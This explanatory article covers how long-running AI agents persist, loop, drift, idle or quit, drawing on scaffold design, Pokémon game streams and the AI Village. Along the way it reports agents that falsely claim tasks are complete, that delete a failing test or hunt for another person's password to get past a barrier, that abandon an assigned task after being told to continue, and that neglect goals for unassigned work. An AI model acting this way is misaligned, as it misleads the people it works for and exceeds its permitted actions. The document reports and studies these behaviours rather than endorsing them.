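# Persistence, looping and early quitting in long-running AI agents from different developers

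## What persistence means for an agent that runs for days

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run a command, edit a file, click on a web page or press a button in a game, then read the result and act again, whereas a chatbot returns text and waits for the next message. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the GPT, Claude and Gemini models, now build agents that pursue one goal for hours, days or weeks with little human help. Over such long runs, some agents work through one setback after another, while others repeat an action that has already failed, let their turns pass without acting, hand the task back early, or report success on unfinished work. In this setting, persistence means that an agent continues to act towards its assigned goal after setbacks, without a person prompting it to continue.

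This behavior depends on both the model and the program around it. That program, the scaffold (some sources say harness or framework), supplies the model's instructions, tools and memory, and determines when the run ends. Explaining why an agent persists therefore requires knowing what each part does, rather than attributing the behavior to the model's character alone.

### The cycle and the program around it

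*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle from the source code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and reports the same basic design in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and other popular agents. The scaffold gives the model standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the user's request, and the history of the run so far. The model replies with text and, if it needs a tool, a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The scaffold executes the request, adds the result to the history, and sends the longer history back to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply contains no tool request, and the user sees that reply.

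A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so its input has to contain everything it should take into account. The input has a maximum size, the context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's reasoning also tends to get worse as the input grows, well before it reaches that limit. A run of several days outgrows the window many times over, and each time the scaffold has to shorten the history, a process called compaction. Usually, the scaffold waits until the window is 90 to 95% full, prompts the model to summarize its work, discards the history and continues from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, 2026). According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), which compares coding agents by their source code, Gemini CLI also has the model check the summary for missing information, and Cline gives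 the model a tool to start compaction itself.

The full record usually survives in storage, but the model no longer sees it. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at the prices and speed of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, summarising the whole record of an 800,000-token session afresh would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes for every call. Scaffolds therefore build each summary on the previous one, so a detail that drops out once stays out unless the agent can find it somewhere else. Codex shows users a warning that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

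Agents mostly use files to store information outside the model's input. An agent can write notes or code to disk and read them later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that also keeps a log of everything that happens in a run. The log is stored outside both the model's input and the sandbox (the closed-off environment where the agent's code runs), and the scaffold can fetch earlier events from it when the model needs them.

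The scaffold also helps determine when a run ends. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a program that ends a run when the model calls a completion tool and reports success or failure, when it replies in plain text with no error outstanding, when three consecutive attempts to recover from an error fail, or when the run reaches a limit on the number of cycles. If items remain on the task list when the model signals completion, this scaffold inserts a reminder before it accepts the ending. It also compares each tool call with the 20 most recent ones to catch repetition. Other programs limit time, retries or money, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) points out that without an effective limit the cycle can run indefinitely. Some of what looks like persistence in a model may therefore come from its scaffold.

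### One bug fix and the ways it can go wrong

Tirmazi and colleagues follow Codex through a small job that, with a few additions, can illustrate every failure that matters in runs of days. A user asks for a fix to a TypeError, a common Python error, in a file named main.py. In the first cycle, the model requests the file's contents. In the second, it traces the error to line 42 and issues a patch. In the third, it runs the project's tests, and their long output pushes the history past the threshold for compaction. In the fourth, the scaffold has to shorten the history before the model can continue. If the test output is lost, the model has no record of what still fails, and if the remark about line 42 is lost, it has no record of having settled on a fix. If only the user's request survives, the model has to start over.

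Now suppose that the user also wrote "leave the test files alone", and that after the patch one test still fails.

The agent's simplest mistake at this point is to rerun the tests without changing anything. This is a loop, and it wastes a cycle producing the same output. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop strictly, as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same observation, so the step adds nothing new. An agent that repeatedly checks on a download is not looping if each check shows progress. A program can apply this rule without human judgement, but the rule misclassifies some cases. If a second patch leaves the same test failing with the same output, the rerun counts as a loop, even though it has shown that the patch did not work. The rule also misses an agent that rewords a useless command each time. A looser definition, any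 repetition that brings back what the agent already had, covers that case but requires judgement to apply.

Goal drift is harder to spot because everything seems to work. The agent tidies the formatting of main.py, adds comments to the neighbouring files, then updates the documentation. Each call is new and succeeds, but the failing test is no nearer to passing. Compaction can cause this drift if the summary describes the job as "improving main.py", which makes the formatting look like the assignment. A summary can also preserve the goal but omit a limit on it. Salle and colleagues explain that the agent can recover its progress by reading its own files, but an instruction such as "leave the test files alone" often exists only in the history, so the agent can't look it up once a summary omits it. The agent may then edit the failing test while still pursuing the right goal.

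Idling means remaining in the run and taking no action when action is possible. For example, while tests run for an hour on a remote machine, an agent might answer "waiting for the results" turn after turn when it could be reading the code that caused the earlier failure. Waiting is fine if there is nothing useful to do in that hour. Whether such a reply counts as idling depends on the scaffold. In Codex's cycle, a reply without a tool request ends the work on that message, so the agent would be stopping. The reply is idling only if the scaffold wakes the agent again, as in *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated online shop that gives the agent a chance to act every 12 simulated hours for a year. For every 30-day stretch, Shi and colleagues compute the share of these chances in which the agent made at least one tool call, and they report the lowest share. This exposes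 a month of silence that the average for an otherwise busy year could obscure. The measure does not detect looping, because an agent that keeps repeating the same tool calls would still get a full score.

A long run can also end badly through premature abandonment or false completion. Suppose an error message names a second function that the agent has not yet opened. Reporting that it could not fix the error would be premature abandonment, while reporting that all tests pass would be false completion. The code is equally broken either way, but the false report is worse for the user because it removes any reason to step in. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) separate the two in their catalogue of agent mistakes, where "gave up too early" covers only abandonment without a claim of success. They also judge each step by the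 evidence the agent had at the time. Any judgment about quitting needs this rule, because giving up almost always looks early in hindsight.

Recovery is a change of approach after a failure that gets the work moving again. For example, the agent opens the second function, finds that it passes text where line 42 expects a number, and patches it, and the test passes. Researchers measure recovery differently. Chen and colleagues count any later action that differs from the repeated one and is not itself a repeat, so opening the second function already qualifies, even if it doesn't help. Rahman and colleagues count a recovery only if the agent eventually solves the task. Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Context, Different Agents*, measure the share of failed tool calls that are followed by a success, which could include a pointless command that happens to run. The same model can therefore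 recover often by one measure and seldom by another. Sourati and colleagues also say that an agent "persists" in any run with three or more actions, which is a sensible threshold for answering a question from data but a very low one for a run that lasts days.

### When carrying on is the wrong thing to do

If the last failing test needs a database and the agent has no password for it, no patch to main.py can make that test pass. The agent is right to quit at that point, after reporting which test still fails and what is missing.

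*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes over-persistence from premature handoff by whether the agent has gathered sufficient evidence of a lasting barrier. Over-persistence is continuing to make fruitless calls or unsafe requests after that point, while premature handoff is stopping before it or abandoning a fault the agent could have repaired. A single database timeout would hardly be sufficient evidence, since timeouts often pass, but a clear message that the login does not exist probably would be.

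Persistence can also do harm. The agent could get the test suite to pass by deleting the failing test or by searching the machine for somebody else's password. The user has ruled out the deletion and would hardly welcome the search, and an agent that gives up easily would try neither. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same trade-off in a real model, reporting that the persistence that makes long-running models useful also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. According to the paper, earlier models stopped at a barrier and returned to the user, but a more persistent one may keep looking for a way around it.

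An agent should decide whether to try again by weighing the chance and value of success against the resources and risks involved. At the start, it cannot tell a hard task from an impossible one, so some wasted effort is reasonable, but its behavior should change as it gathers evidence.

Counting hours or steps cannot show which models persist well, because an agent that never stops would score highest. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses pairs of tasks that share an environment and differ in one detail, such as a missing tool or a record that contradicts another, so that the agent should act on only one of them. The agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most a quarter. To decline a task, the agent has to refuse openly or ask for clarification; silently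 halting halfway does not count. It also has to decline in time. For example, if a traveller wants to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, the agent should check for a free seat before it cancels, because if there is none, explaining afterwards leaves the traveller with no flight.

### Family, generation or scaffold

When one agent works for a week and another stops after an hour, there are three broad places to look for the cause.

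An agent's persistence could depend mainly on its developer, its generation or its scaffold. If a developer's data and training methods carry over from one release to the next, its later models should behave alike under any scaffold. If each release brings new training that changes the model's habits, a model may resemble competitors' models from the same period more than its own predecessor. If the scaffold's instructions, summaries, reminders and stopping rules produce most of the behavior, the same model should behave differently when the software changes.

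| What changes | Family trait | Generation effect | Scaffold effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the scaffold | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |
| Only the release, within one developer's family | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes | Behaviour stays the same |
| Only the developer | The same difference appears release after release | Any difference shifts with new releases | Models behave alike |

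These predictions are only useful where one thing changes at a time. In ordinary use, a new model often arrives with new instructions and tools, so nobody can tell which of them made the difference. Sourati and colleagues avoid this by keeping the model, tools, limits and basic prompt fixed while switching three additions on and off in all eight combinations: a written description of the data, a division of the work among several agents, and compaction. Shi and colleagues run each of eight models under two scaffolds, the minimal ReAct and the fuller Hermes, which adds planning, memory and code execution. That design can reveal a scaffold effect, but it includes only one Claude model, so it cannot distinguish a habit of the Claude family from a habit of one Claude release. Doing so would require several releases from each of several developers, all under the same scaffold.

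The hypotheses can also be true at the same time. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, and that compaction alone was not enough to prevent this. Its engineers used full resets, in which the scaffold clears the history and starts a fresh agent with handoff notes. With the next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, the habit had largely gone and the resets were no longer necessary. This is a developer's account of its own product, not a controlled experiment, but it illustrates how a scaffold can matter a great deal for one release and hardly at all for the next. Successive models could also share a family trait that one scaffold hides and another brings out.

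## Pokémon streams: where models got stuck and what freed them

In February 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic set Claude to play a Pokémon game live on the streaming site Twitch. Independent developers soon built similar streams around OpenAI's and Google's models, and the labs later gave them some support, according to Mint's *How playing Pokémon became the ultimate test of AI’s intelligence* (2026). Viewers could follow an agent's reasoning alongside its moves, often for weeks at a time, and much of what they saw was the agent walking in circles.

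### What the game demands

Pokémon Red and Pokémon Blue are nearly identical Game Boy games from 1996. The player walks through towns and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and sends them into battle. The player earns a badge for beating each of eight gym leaders, then goes through a cave called Victory Road and fights a series of battles against the Elite Four and the Champion. An average person finishes Red in about 26 hours.

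Language models playing Pokémon have often needed tens of thousands of actions, and the game gives them little feedback along the way. It keeps no running score, and nothing on the screen shows that a model has spent six hours in the wrong corridor. Many obstacles also require a change of plan. For instance, a small tree blocks a path until one of the player's Pokémon uses a move called Cut, which the player gets from the captain of a ship in another town. The agent has to leave the path, find the captain, and come back with some record of why it wanted to get through. Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University told Mint that tracking a model's progress over such a long period is closer to the work people now give agents than asking it separate questions.

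Pokémon also tests prior knowledge and vision, so it isn't a clean test of persistence. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* (2026), an anonymous viewer's account edited by Julian Bradshaw, points out that the models were all trained on walkthroughs. They often recall the plot and the rough location of important items, but know little about how to solve individual puzzles. Early models could also barely make out the pixelated screen. An agent may circle a tree for days because it can't see it, and a viewer may mistake this for stubbornness.

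### The record from 2025 to 2026

The table below lists the main runs. Crystal and FireRed are later games in the series. A light scaffold supplies little more than screenshots, basic help with walking and a place for notes. A heavy scaffold adds features like helper agents, a map of explored areas and more data from the game's memory.

Most of the figures come from *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, a collection of short posts from 2025 and 2026. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) lists the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro runs. The entries for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are from *A Year Late*, and the step count for Opus 4.7 is from *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of AI forecasts.

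| Model | Game | Scaffold | Furthest point | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Red | Light | Third badge | Over 200,000 actions |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) | Blue | Heavy, changed during the run | Finished | About 106,500 actions, 816 hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version (2025) | Blue | Heavy | Finished | 36,801 actions, 406 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Red | Light | Third badge when reported | 54,000 actions, about 380 hours |
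| o3 (2025) | Red | Heavy | Finished | About 18,000 actions, 388 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Red | Custom | Finished | 6,470 steps |
| Gemini 3 Pro (by early 2026) | Crystal | Custom | Finished | No comparable count |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (to early 2026) | Red | Light | Victory Road | 50,000 steps in Silph Co. and 112,000 in Cinnabar Mansion alone |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Red | Light | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there |
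| Claude Opus 4.7 (May 2026) | Red | Light, with new tools | Finished | About 112,000 steps, 325 hours |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | FireRed | Heavy | Finished | About 51 hours |
| Claude Fable (2026) | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished | Just over 50 hours |

The counts can't be used to rank the models because, as Karten and colleagues point out, the projects use "steps", "actions" and "turns" without a shared definition. The streams also freeze the game while the model reasons, so a model loses no game time by thinking slowly. Even Claude's steps changed over time, as Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of button presses in one step than earlier versions. A commenter on *A Year Late* suspected that Opus 4.7 needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

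The scaffolds explain much of the early gap between developers. The 2025 finishers in the table all had custom support, whereas the Claude models that stalled at the third badge had little. GPT-5.1's run weakens that explanation somewhat, since it finished Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours with a fairly minimal scaffold. The Claude models' results also vary widely even though their scaffold stayed light throughout, so something else changed between releases.

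Claude Fable's run is the most striking and the hardest to check. An average person takes about 30 hours to finish FireRed, so 50 hours from screenshots alone would be close to human pace. But Anthropic released only two short, edited videos and quickly took one down. Without a full recording, nobody outside Anthropic can count how often Fable got stuck or see how it recovered. *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* also raises the possibility that earlier Pokémon runs were in the training data.

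### Mt. Moon: a route that did not exist

Mt. Moon is a maze of tunnels between the first and second badges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet once spent 69 hours there, according to *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous experimenter's report. It got stuck partly because it wrongly assumed that it could bypass the cave and reach Vermilion City, a later destination, by another route. It spent long hours searching a blank rock wall for this route, and a failed search did little to disprove the idea because there was always another stretch of wall to try. Claude eventually got through, probably more by luck than by any change of plan, since the time it needed varied widely between attempts depending on where it happened to wander.

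During its third run through the game, Claude got out of the Mt. Moon cave by deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center, the game's hospital. This was inventive, but Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* (2025) reports that Claude then wrongly concluded it was through the cave and deleted all its notes on it. It had to face the same maze again without them.

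The longest cycle involved a Diglett, a Pokémon that can dig back to the entrance of a cave. Claude would go in, get stuck, dig out and start again, and by the time of *Research Notes* it had done this more than 100 times. Digging out is a reasonable response to being lost, but it also erased Claude's progress. This may not strictly count as a loop, since the agent may take different turns on each trip. The public run ended with three badges.

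Opus 4.5 later crossed Mt. Moon in about 1,000 steps, but Gemini 2.5 Pro got lost there after it had won the game, when its developer left the stream running. A commenter on *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* blamed the scaffold's map, which had guided Gemini during the original run by showing unexplored areas as blank. Once Gemini had explored the whole cave, there were no blank areas left to guide it.

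### Four days around a gym

Opus 4.5 first got stuck at the gym of Erika, the fourth gym leader. It circled the gym for four days without realizing that one of its Pokémon had to cut down a tree, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported in *小孩輕鬆通關AI竟卡關Pokémon四天？* (2026).

Over roughly 8,000 steps, Claude walked around the top of the gym looking for an open path and tried to pass through solid walls. Its reasoning included the fact that Cut had something to do with getting in, so it tried to cut through the roof. The tree was sometimes visible on the screen, but Claude was searching for a gap and walked past it.

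Claude got unstuck by giving up on the gym for a while and going to the Team Rocket Hideout, a dungeon that players can do first. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost immediately. Nobody reran the episode to find out why, but by then the scaffold had probably summarized away much of the history of failed circuits, including Claude's fixed belief that there was an open path.

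### Silph Co.: a key on the floor

Silph Co. is an office tower with many floors and locked doors. The player needs a Card Key, which lies on the ground in a remote part of the building. Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to notice them, even though the scaffold marked them with a small text label. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it usually dismissed the key as an irrelevant character.

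So Claude searched floors it had already searched. The building was also too large for its notes, which made it harder to track what it had ruled out. *A Year Late* puts the stay at just over 50,000 steps, compared with 29,000 for the whole game up to then. Then, on one trip, Claude picked up the key, and viewers could find no reason for the change.

This took persistence, since a person would probably have quit weeks earlier. But Pokémon is unusually forgiving of this behavior because it has no deadline and a wasted week does no damage. Even a poor search may turn up the key in 50,000 steps, though the same search would have failed on a paid job with a budget.

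Opus 4.7 got stuck in the tower because it mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt. It already had the Card Key but couldn't work out where to use it. It gave up sooner, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

### Victory Road and the run that finished

After Silph Co., Opus 4.5 spent 112,000 steps in Cinnabar Mansion, where switches open and close barriers. It failed to connect the switches with the barriers they moved, and wrote its mistakes into its notes. It then reached Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches, but it could not see the switches. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two weeks later, and the stream started over with that model.

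Opus 4.6 got to Victory Road in about 30,000 steps and then stalled for months. It solved one puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Later puzzles had too many tiles for this to work, and the model started to doubt that there was a switch.

Viewers disagreed about the cause. *A Year Late* attributes the problem to poor vision. A commenter who had watched the run replied that Opus 4.6 did notice an odd-looking tile, sometimes guessing that it was a switch and sometimes dismissing it as decoration. At one point it wrote down what the switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its memory. If the commenter is right, better vision would not have been enough, because Claude also needed to test its guess and keep a record of the answer.

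Opus 4.7 could see the switches, and it finished the game in May 2026. In one puzzle, its notes and saved screenshots showed a switch to the left, but nearly a day passed before it kept pushing the boulder left. Still, it was quicker to try something else when an approach failed. *on getting unstuck*, a short commentary on the win, attributes it to gradual improvement in several abilities, including memory and spatial reasoning, with some help from the scaffold.

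Opus 4.7 also changed course when it didn't need to. When it had difficulty in a dark cave called Rock Tunnel, it went to get Flash, a move that lights up caves for human players. It didn't need Flash because the scaffold already highlighted the tiles it could walk on. According to another commenter, it also went back and forth between dungeons that it could have finished one at a time. The main account nonetheless describes Opus 4.7 as slightly more stubborn than 4.6. Because observers disagree so much about the run, their impressions are weak evidence about the model's temperament.

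Chance also played a part. Opus 4.7 had thrown away the item that teaches Dig, the escape move behind the Mt. Moon cycle, because its party was full of Pokémon that couldn't learn it. Discarding the item removed an easy way to quit, and one commenter thought this had saved the run from repeated resets in Victory Road. Another thought Dig would only have wasted time, since Claude's notes on the boulder puzzles were good enough for it to solve them again quickly.

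### Gemini under pressure

Setbacks can also make an agent's decisions worse. HK01 reports that Google observed its model seeming to fall into a kind of "panic" and reasoning less well when Pokémon fainted in battle. Karten and colleagues, who cite Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) for that observation, saw something similar in competitive Pokémon battles. Weaker models made a small tactical error and then made more, losing games they could still have won.

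"Panic" describes the model's text and the choices that follow it, neither of which shows that the model feels anything. The timing matters for persistence because the agent reasons worst just when it most needs a new plan. Gemini kept playing, however. In its 406-hour run, the newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro needed seven attempts to beat the Elite Four and the Champion, partly because its Pokémon were at a lower level than in the first run.

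Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced despairing messages outside games, and Claude models showed a related pattern in Pokémon. Hershey told viewers that Opus 4 kept better track of what it had done and so became "more distressed" when it could not solve something. It would note that it had already spent 100 steps on a problem, and he had to do more to convince it that nothing was wrong. A record of failed attempts can help an agent change its approach, but it may also fill the agent's input with reports of failure.

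### What Claude and Gemini had to work with

Hershey's scaffold showed Claude a screenshot, with colors marking the walkable tiles, and some text from the game's memory, such as the name of the current location. Claude could have the scaffold move the character to a chosen tile, but only one on the screen. For everything else, Claude relied on its notes.

Gemini had much more help. Comanici and colleagues describe a text map that showed each area only after Gemini had explored it. The scaffold summarized the history every 100 turns. Every 25 turns, a separate copy of the model, called Guidance Gemini, reviewed the play and pointed out mistakes, including hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact). Another helper solved the boulder puzzles in Victory Road, the kind that also held up two Claude models.

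Some of the agents' success at persisting came from these aids. A map with unexplored areas gives a lost agent somewhere new to go, and a regular review can interrupt a loop that the main model has not noticed. Claude's stream had a reviewer for a while, "Critic Claude", but Hershey later removed it along with some visual hints and general advice. For Opus 4.7 he added tools to zoom in on the screen and save screenshots. The Claude scaffold therefore became weaker in some ways and stronger in others while the models improved, and no one has run the old models on the new version.

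The developer changed Gemini's scaffold during its first winning run. In April 2025, after Gemini became badly confused in a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout, he added a helper that could plan routes, and Gemini then solved the maze. He had earlier told it to stay on the right floor, but it left anyway. He also kept adding to the prompt, including a reminder to use Surf, a move for crossing water, on long journeys.

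The second run took about a third as many actions, but it used both a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a more developed scaffold, and either could explain the drop. Comanici and colleagues report that changing the model strongly affected this agent's performance, so performance didn't depend on the scaffold alone. Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished Blue without the map, the route and boulder helpers, or the ready-made data on walkable tiles, though it could still write its own programs to find routes. *A Year Late* describes this scaffold as comparable to Claude's, which suggests that much of Gemini's early lead came from extra help that later models didn't need.

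In a September 2026 run of Pokémon Red, almost all the recovery came from outside the model playing the game. That model, Jev from TypeSafe AI, picks from a list of options. It is not a language model and does not read the screen. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) describes how Jev finished the game in under a week while Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote Jev's options whenever it got stuck. The project's log has 474 changes to the scaffold, most of them paired with a failure. Jev walked into one closed entrance 53 times and crossed the same ladder in Rock Tunnel 124 times in ten minutes. In a separate project, another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the starting town.

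### Three models on one basic scaffold

*Research Notes* tried to remove the difference in scaffolding by running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red with a scaffold that started as a basic version of Hershey's.

All three models had trouble in the bedroom where the game begins. They usually headed for the bed or a plant, confidently said the stairs were there, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before finding the real ones more or less by accident. On one of several attempts, o3 went straight to the stairs, but it then got stuck for hundreds of actions trying to pick up its first Pokémon because it had recorded the position of the balls slightly wrong. On another occasion, it spent 800 actions, costing about $100, treating something else as a Pokémon Center.

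The experimenter attributed this to o3 retaining its context unusually well, including its mistakes. Gemini also tended to rely on errors in its own history over what was on the screen. Claude made the same kind of error but was better at occasionally discarding an earlier claim as nonsense. Extra instructions did not fix the problem in o3, and the experimenter suggested wiping its whole context every 1,000 steps if it had not left a location.

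Some changes to the scaffold helped more than others. Claude mostly ignored colored squares that marked where it had already been. It used them better in a forest maze after the prompt told it to perform a "depth-first search", which means following one branch to its end before trying the next. Even then, it lost confidence just short of the exit. A second model call that reviewed the play often broke simple loops, but it occasionally made matters worse by repeating a false belief from the main conversation.

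This comparison is better evidence about the models than the streams are, because it removes the large differences in maps and helpers. Small differences remained, since each model received the game's text in a format that suited it. The runs were also short and few, and the experimenter kept adjusting the setup. The conclusion was that Gemini was not clearly better than Claude on the same scaffold, and that its lead on the streams might come from being able to see one tree that Claude couldn't. Claude was more willing to drop a false claim, but this didn't keep the same release from repeatedly digging itself out of Mt. Moon on the stream.

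### Attempts at a fair race

Karten and colleagues built a common test for a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Each agent plays Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym, and the test measures every agent's progress by the same 15 milestones. It counts one action each time an agent sends button presses to the game. The game keeps running while the agent reasons, so an agent that deliberates at length loses time.

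Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the route. The winner took 40 minutes with a system that used a language model to write scripts for parts of the task and then trained small neural networks on them. The best entry that relied on a language model throughout took 1 hour and 29 minutes, slightly longer than the average human player. Another team came fifth by time but used the fewest actions, 649 against the winner's 1,608. Even with shared definitions, which agent looks efficient depends on whether time or actions are measured.

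The paper's clearest result is that the same models failed or succeeded depending on their scaffold. Without one, leading models achieved effectively nothing. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations with game characters. General coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also lost track of what they were doing over thousands of decisions, and often made wrong assumptions about how far they had got. The same underlying models succeeded with a scaffold that Karten and colleagues had built for the game, which had better memory and more detailed plans.

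Karten and colleagues also report that model families fail in different ways. They list corrupted memory that leads to further errors, switching back and forth between goals, overcommitting to a plan, and paralysis from too much computation. This is consistent with a family trait, though their battle results show that releases within a family can also differ a lot. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 56% expected chance of beating a random opponent from the pool of language models, while Gemini 3 Flash had 82%, both using the competition's standard battle scaffold. The best Gemini and GPT models were almost level, at 91% and 90%. Battles last only about 20 turns, so these numbers measure skill more than persistence.

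*SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, all through the open-source coding agent OpenCode, and measured how many frames of Pokémon Blue passed before they earned the first badge. Claude Opus 5 took 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol 283,474 and Grok 4.6 477,140, against a human record of about 40,435. At the Game Boy's speed of roughly 60 frames a second, that is about 45 minutes of play for Opus 5 and over two hours for Grok. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, stalled early in the game, around when the player receives the Pokédex, an electronic encyclopedia of Pokémon.

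Three models reached a badge through a coding agent, which is encouraging given how badly such agents did in Emerald. But the games and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that newer models no longer need specialized scaffolds.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether an agent can improve a route that already works. Fujinuma and colleagues gave models the full sequence of button presses from Opus 5's run and 200 rounds to edit it. The route started at almost four times the human record, and every model finished close to that starting point. In SuperTux, a simpler platform game, seven runs that began with a slow working route ended within 12% of its length. When models had to find a route from scratch, five of the six that tried produced one roughly four to five times faster than their own edited version. Having a working plan apparently kept the models from looking for a better one, whereas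 the agents at Erika's gym and in Mt. Moon were stuck on plans that failed.

### What these runs can say about families

The streams are the closest thing to a test of one model family across its releases, because many versions of Claude played Pokémon Red with a light scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated an escape more than 100 times, Opus 4.5 searched one building for weeks, and Opus 4.7 sometimes left dungeons too readily. If the viewers' accounts are right, these differences look more like a change between generations than a fixed trait, though Hershey's adjustments to the scaffold could explain part of the change.

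The comparison between developers is even weaker, because most releases have one public run or none, and small accidents can decide how a run goes. For example, Gemini once failed the Safari Zone stage because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. A serious comparison might take ten full playthroughs per model. At the pace of 2025, that could have taken a year, and newer models would have replaced the ones under test by then.

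As far as the published accounts show, a model on these streams could abandon a gym or a cave but had no way to end the game. Whenever it stopped making progress, the scaffold called it again. The streams therefore don't show whether a model would have handed the task back if it could. Claude's weeks in Silph Co., for example, show only how it searched when it had to continue.

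## The AI Village: quitting, drifting and waiting on open-ended goals

An agent lost in Pokémon has one goal and little else to do. The AI Village, which has run every weekday since April 2025, gives models from several developers looser goals, such as raising money for charity or finding readers for a blog, and computers on which they could do almost anything else. An agent there can neglect its goal for a spreadsheet, declare the work finished, or post "I will wait" until the day's session ends. It can't leave, so quitting in the Village means dropping the goal while the run continues. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* (2026), a description by the project's director, the server sends a new screenshot after every reply and prompts the agent for another action, in a cycle that never ends.

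### A computer each and one group chat

The charity behind the website AI Digest runs the Village. Each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* (Tekofsky), the organizers' review of the first nine months, covers 16 goals and 19 models: eight from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, two from Google and one each from xAI and DeepSeek. The agents got a new goal every one to four weeks and spent 20 to 80 hours of running time on each. They ran for two hours a day at first and about four by the end of the year, so an agent that spent two weeks on something in June 2025 was active for roughly 20 hours.

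Memory works much as it did on the Pokémon streams, but over a far longer period. About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to condense its recent history into notes in a file. The agent shortens the file when it gets too long and keeps it when the goal changes, so it can start its tenth goal with a written record of what went wrong in the previous nine.

Humans also intervened, especially early on. Viewers could post in the group chat until the summer of 2025, and Binksmith recalls that they helped stuck agents, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. From July to September, the organizers stepped in when agents seemed to give up or met technical problems they could not overcome. A person may therefore have ended some episodes, so it is hard to say how long an agent would have stayed stuck. By June 2026, the organizers were sending about one to four steering messages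 in a 20-hour week.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and a trap that did not exist

In the summer of 2025, the agents competed to make the most profit from online merchandise shops. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product. It kept misclicking but blamed the software in its messages. It concluded that it was trapped and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

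Tekofsky suggests the belief may have sustained itself because Gemini recorded its errors in memory as faults in the interface, so it already expected a fault when it misclicked again. More effort didn't help, since every failed attempt seemed to confirm the diagnosis. Gemini had been making an effort; according to AI Digest's timeline, it spent three days just before the contest debugging the source code of its web browser.

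The organizers then repaired Gemini's computer and talked with the model until it "felt better", according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini* (2026). Because they did both, it's unclear whether the repair or the conversation helped. They also had Gemini write about what had looked like a mental health crisis, and published its account as *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*. If the title is accurate, Gemini did eventually make sales, but according to the timeline it never listed a product. A Claude model wrote the timeline's summaries, which may contain mistakes, according to a warning on the site.

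A chess tournament later that year is a clearer case of premature abandonment. On the last day, Gemini 2.5 Pro asked the help desk to fix "game-breaking bugs", and the staff replied that Gemini could do its best with workarounds, since the tournament was almost over. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz, 2026) reports that Gemini called the staff's behavior "deeply disappointing" and dropped out. It then declared itself the historian of what it saw as an injustice and watched the others struggle. Kozobarich and Horwitz are unaffiliated viewers who describe their article as far from scientific, but the basic facts fit the definition well because the other agents were still playing and Gemini had been told that it could too.

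### Spreadsheets, bug reports and other detours

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 instead kept working, but often on something nobody had assigned. Tekofsky describes both as notorious for neglecting goals in favor of spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. According to AI Digest, while the other agents tried to complete as many games as they could in one week of August 2025, o3 spent the entire week scrolling through its browser history looking for a spreadsheet. During the previous goal, it had spent days trying to scroll through the version history of another spreadsheet.

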